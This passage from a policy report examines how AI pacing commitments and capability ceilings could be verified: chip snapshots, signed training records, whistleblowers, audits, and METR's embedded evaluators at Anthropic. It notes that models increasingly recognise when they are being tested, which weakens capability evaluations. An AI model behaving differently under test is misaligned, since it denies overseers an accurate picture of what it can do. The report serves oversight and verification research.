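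| Signed records of training runs | Whether the company has altered its account | Signing is routine; proving that the account was true is not | Low until inspectors open the records |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and uses its models | Under way at Anthropic, without common standards | High inside the company; the public may see little |
| Outside audits | Whether controls worked over a past period | Auditors exist, but standards are unsettled | Moderate, under confidentiality agreements |
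| Whistleblower protection | Hidden projects and false records | Could start now | Low, if reports go only to a small trusted office |
| National intelligence | Undeclared data centres and projects | In use | The watching country may be unable to share its evidence |

The technical methods go back to a design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model the chip was working on. The owner would keep a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of every training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run. If a forbidden run used 10% of the chips, a random sample of only 30 would include at least one of that run's chips about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

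Shavit warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. That number is now in the millions. Some newer chips have suitable features, but Baker and colleagues think governments cannot yet rely on them against a capable opponent. Devices outside the chips could be easier to add to existing data centres. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and other devices measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Both sides would have to examine the devices so that neither could tamper with them or use them for spying.

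These devices are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a box that would use network taps to record an AI data centre's traffic for later checking. The recordings could show what a declared data centre did, but the design does not cover undeclared ones. Nobody has yet shown that such a box can withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it.

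Signed records are simpler. A company puts its code, data and settings through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, signs the fingerprint and gives it to an inspector. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but if anyone later changes the records, they will no longer match it. A company could still sign a false record at the start. To guard against this, Shavit suggested repeating part of the training to see whether it produces the saved snapshot.

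People can reveal things that devices miss. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding AI whistleblowers. It offers people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. If each person on a secret project has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. Whistleblowers will therefore become less useful if AI lets a small team do the work of a large one.

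Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other country's permission. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START accepted such monitoring and barred each side from interfering with it. But if an agency finds a hidden project, its government has to convince others without exposing its sources, which is difficult. A right to inspect suspicious sites could help, but countries may hesitate to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that none ever has.

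Outside auditors would see more of a company's records than a whistleblower does, but usually after the event. Six companies promised audits in the White House Accord, but these will go to their own boards, so they would do little to reassure a rival or the Chinese government. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that it is doing no forbidden research. This would take little effort and would make an honest employee decide whether to lie, but it would not stop a well-organised violator.

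None of these methods has to be very good by itself. If three independent methods each had a 15% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 39%, which is above the one third needed in the two-developer game. But the methods have to be independent, and a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can probably also control what its officials say in interviews.

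### What did evaluators learn inside Anthropic?

The best test so far of any of these methods took place at Anthropic in 2026. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". On 15 October the company announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators are working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see more than the company publishes, and they publish their conclusions.

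METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed employee surveys, staffing data, training compute, and test results for released and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

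This is useful evidence for pacing, because an outsider who counted only chips would have missed the change. But the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

The evaluators also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, and METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves. Another company might accept METR's conclusions without that evidence, but a foreign government probably would not.

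A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has acknowledged the social ties. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, answers part of the criticism. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Evaluators who were merely protecting the company would probably not have published that finding. But METR still lacks authority, since Anthropic can withdraw its access.

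Governments have stronger arrangements in other industries. Since 1978, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They work for the regulator, so the plant's owner cannot send them away. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced work with a second evaluator, acknowledges that embedded AI evaluation has no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would ease the staff shortage, but evaluators who depend on AI companies for their income may find it hard to stay independent.

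### Could evaluators check the 14-day wait?

During its 14-day wait, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Evaluators inside the company could check the promise in four steps:

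1. They take a signed fingerprint of the finished model, which fixes the date when the wait begins.
2. They test whether the model is better than its predecessors, and so whether the promise applies.
3. For the next 14 days they examine the records of who used the model and for what.
4. They interview researchers and compare their answers with changes to the company's code.

Six people could not read all of a large company's records, but software could pick out suspicious cases for them. AI companies already use such software to detect misuse by customers. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to make it detect AI research too, but much harder to prove to outsiders that it covered every use of the model.

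The promise's wording is a bigger problem than the technology. "Aimed at" makes the promise depend on a researcher's purpose. Using a model to find mistakes in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable, so two honest evaluators might disagree about whether the promise allows it. Anthropic could avoid most of these disputes by banning all use of the new model in AI research during the wait, except for a published list of safety tests. It would also have to define when training ends, since developers train models in several stages.

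A company gains little from breaking a two-week wait, so evaluators would not need a high chance of detecting a breach to deter it. If cheating raised a developer's payoff in the game only from 3 to 3.2, a detection chance of just over 9% would be enough. Companies would gain more from breaking the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, so it would need closer checking.

The wait is easy to check partly because it requires little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Evaluators can confirm that a company has kept its promise, but the promise may still be inadequate.

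A joint wait between the United States and China would be far harder to verify. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its models are serving customers or designing new models. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant chips in both countries to be confident that neither was cheating. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its developers' research. For now, companies could verify a wait through evaluators they both trust, but rival states could not verify one for themselves.

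### Could they check a ceiling on capability?

A ceiling, such as the shared limits OpenAI has proposed, would require developers to stop when a model reached an agreed level. Evaluators would test each model during training and again before the company used it. They would need access to every frontier model, including secret ones, and would have to repeat the tests when a company gave an old model better tools.

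Tests can show that a model has passed the ceiling but cannot prove that it hasn't, because testers may not have found the best way to use the model and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Scher concludes that nobody can yet set a reliable upper bound on what an AI system can do. Test results are therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for confirming that a developer has complied.

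Results close to a treaty's limit would cause disputes even if everyone were honest. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company considered a higher factor plausible in the confidential version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A treaty with a limit of 2 would have to specify which measure counts, who decides, and what happens when the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, as METR's did. If a developer had to stop as soon as the upper estimate passed 2, it would sometimes stop too early, but if it could wait until the lower estimate did, it might stop far too late.

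Secrecy is another obstacle, because no developer wants to hand its best model to a rival's government. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing centres that both sides can inspect and physically secure. A developer could bring its model to one of them, run the agreed tests there and let only the scores leave. Nobody has built such a centre for this purpose, but two willing governments could manage it, and they could practise on models that are already public.

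Until tests improve, a ceiling on capability would also need a limit on compute to support it. Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres for forbidden runs and test models for unexpected jumps in ability. If a model improved much more than its declared training could explain, inspectors would have reason to ask for the records.
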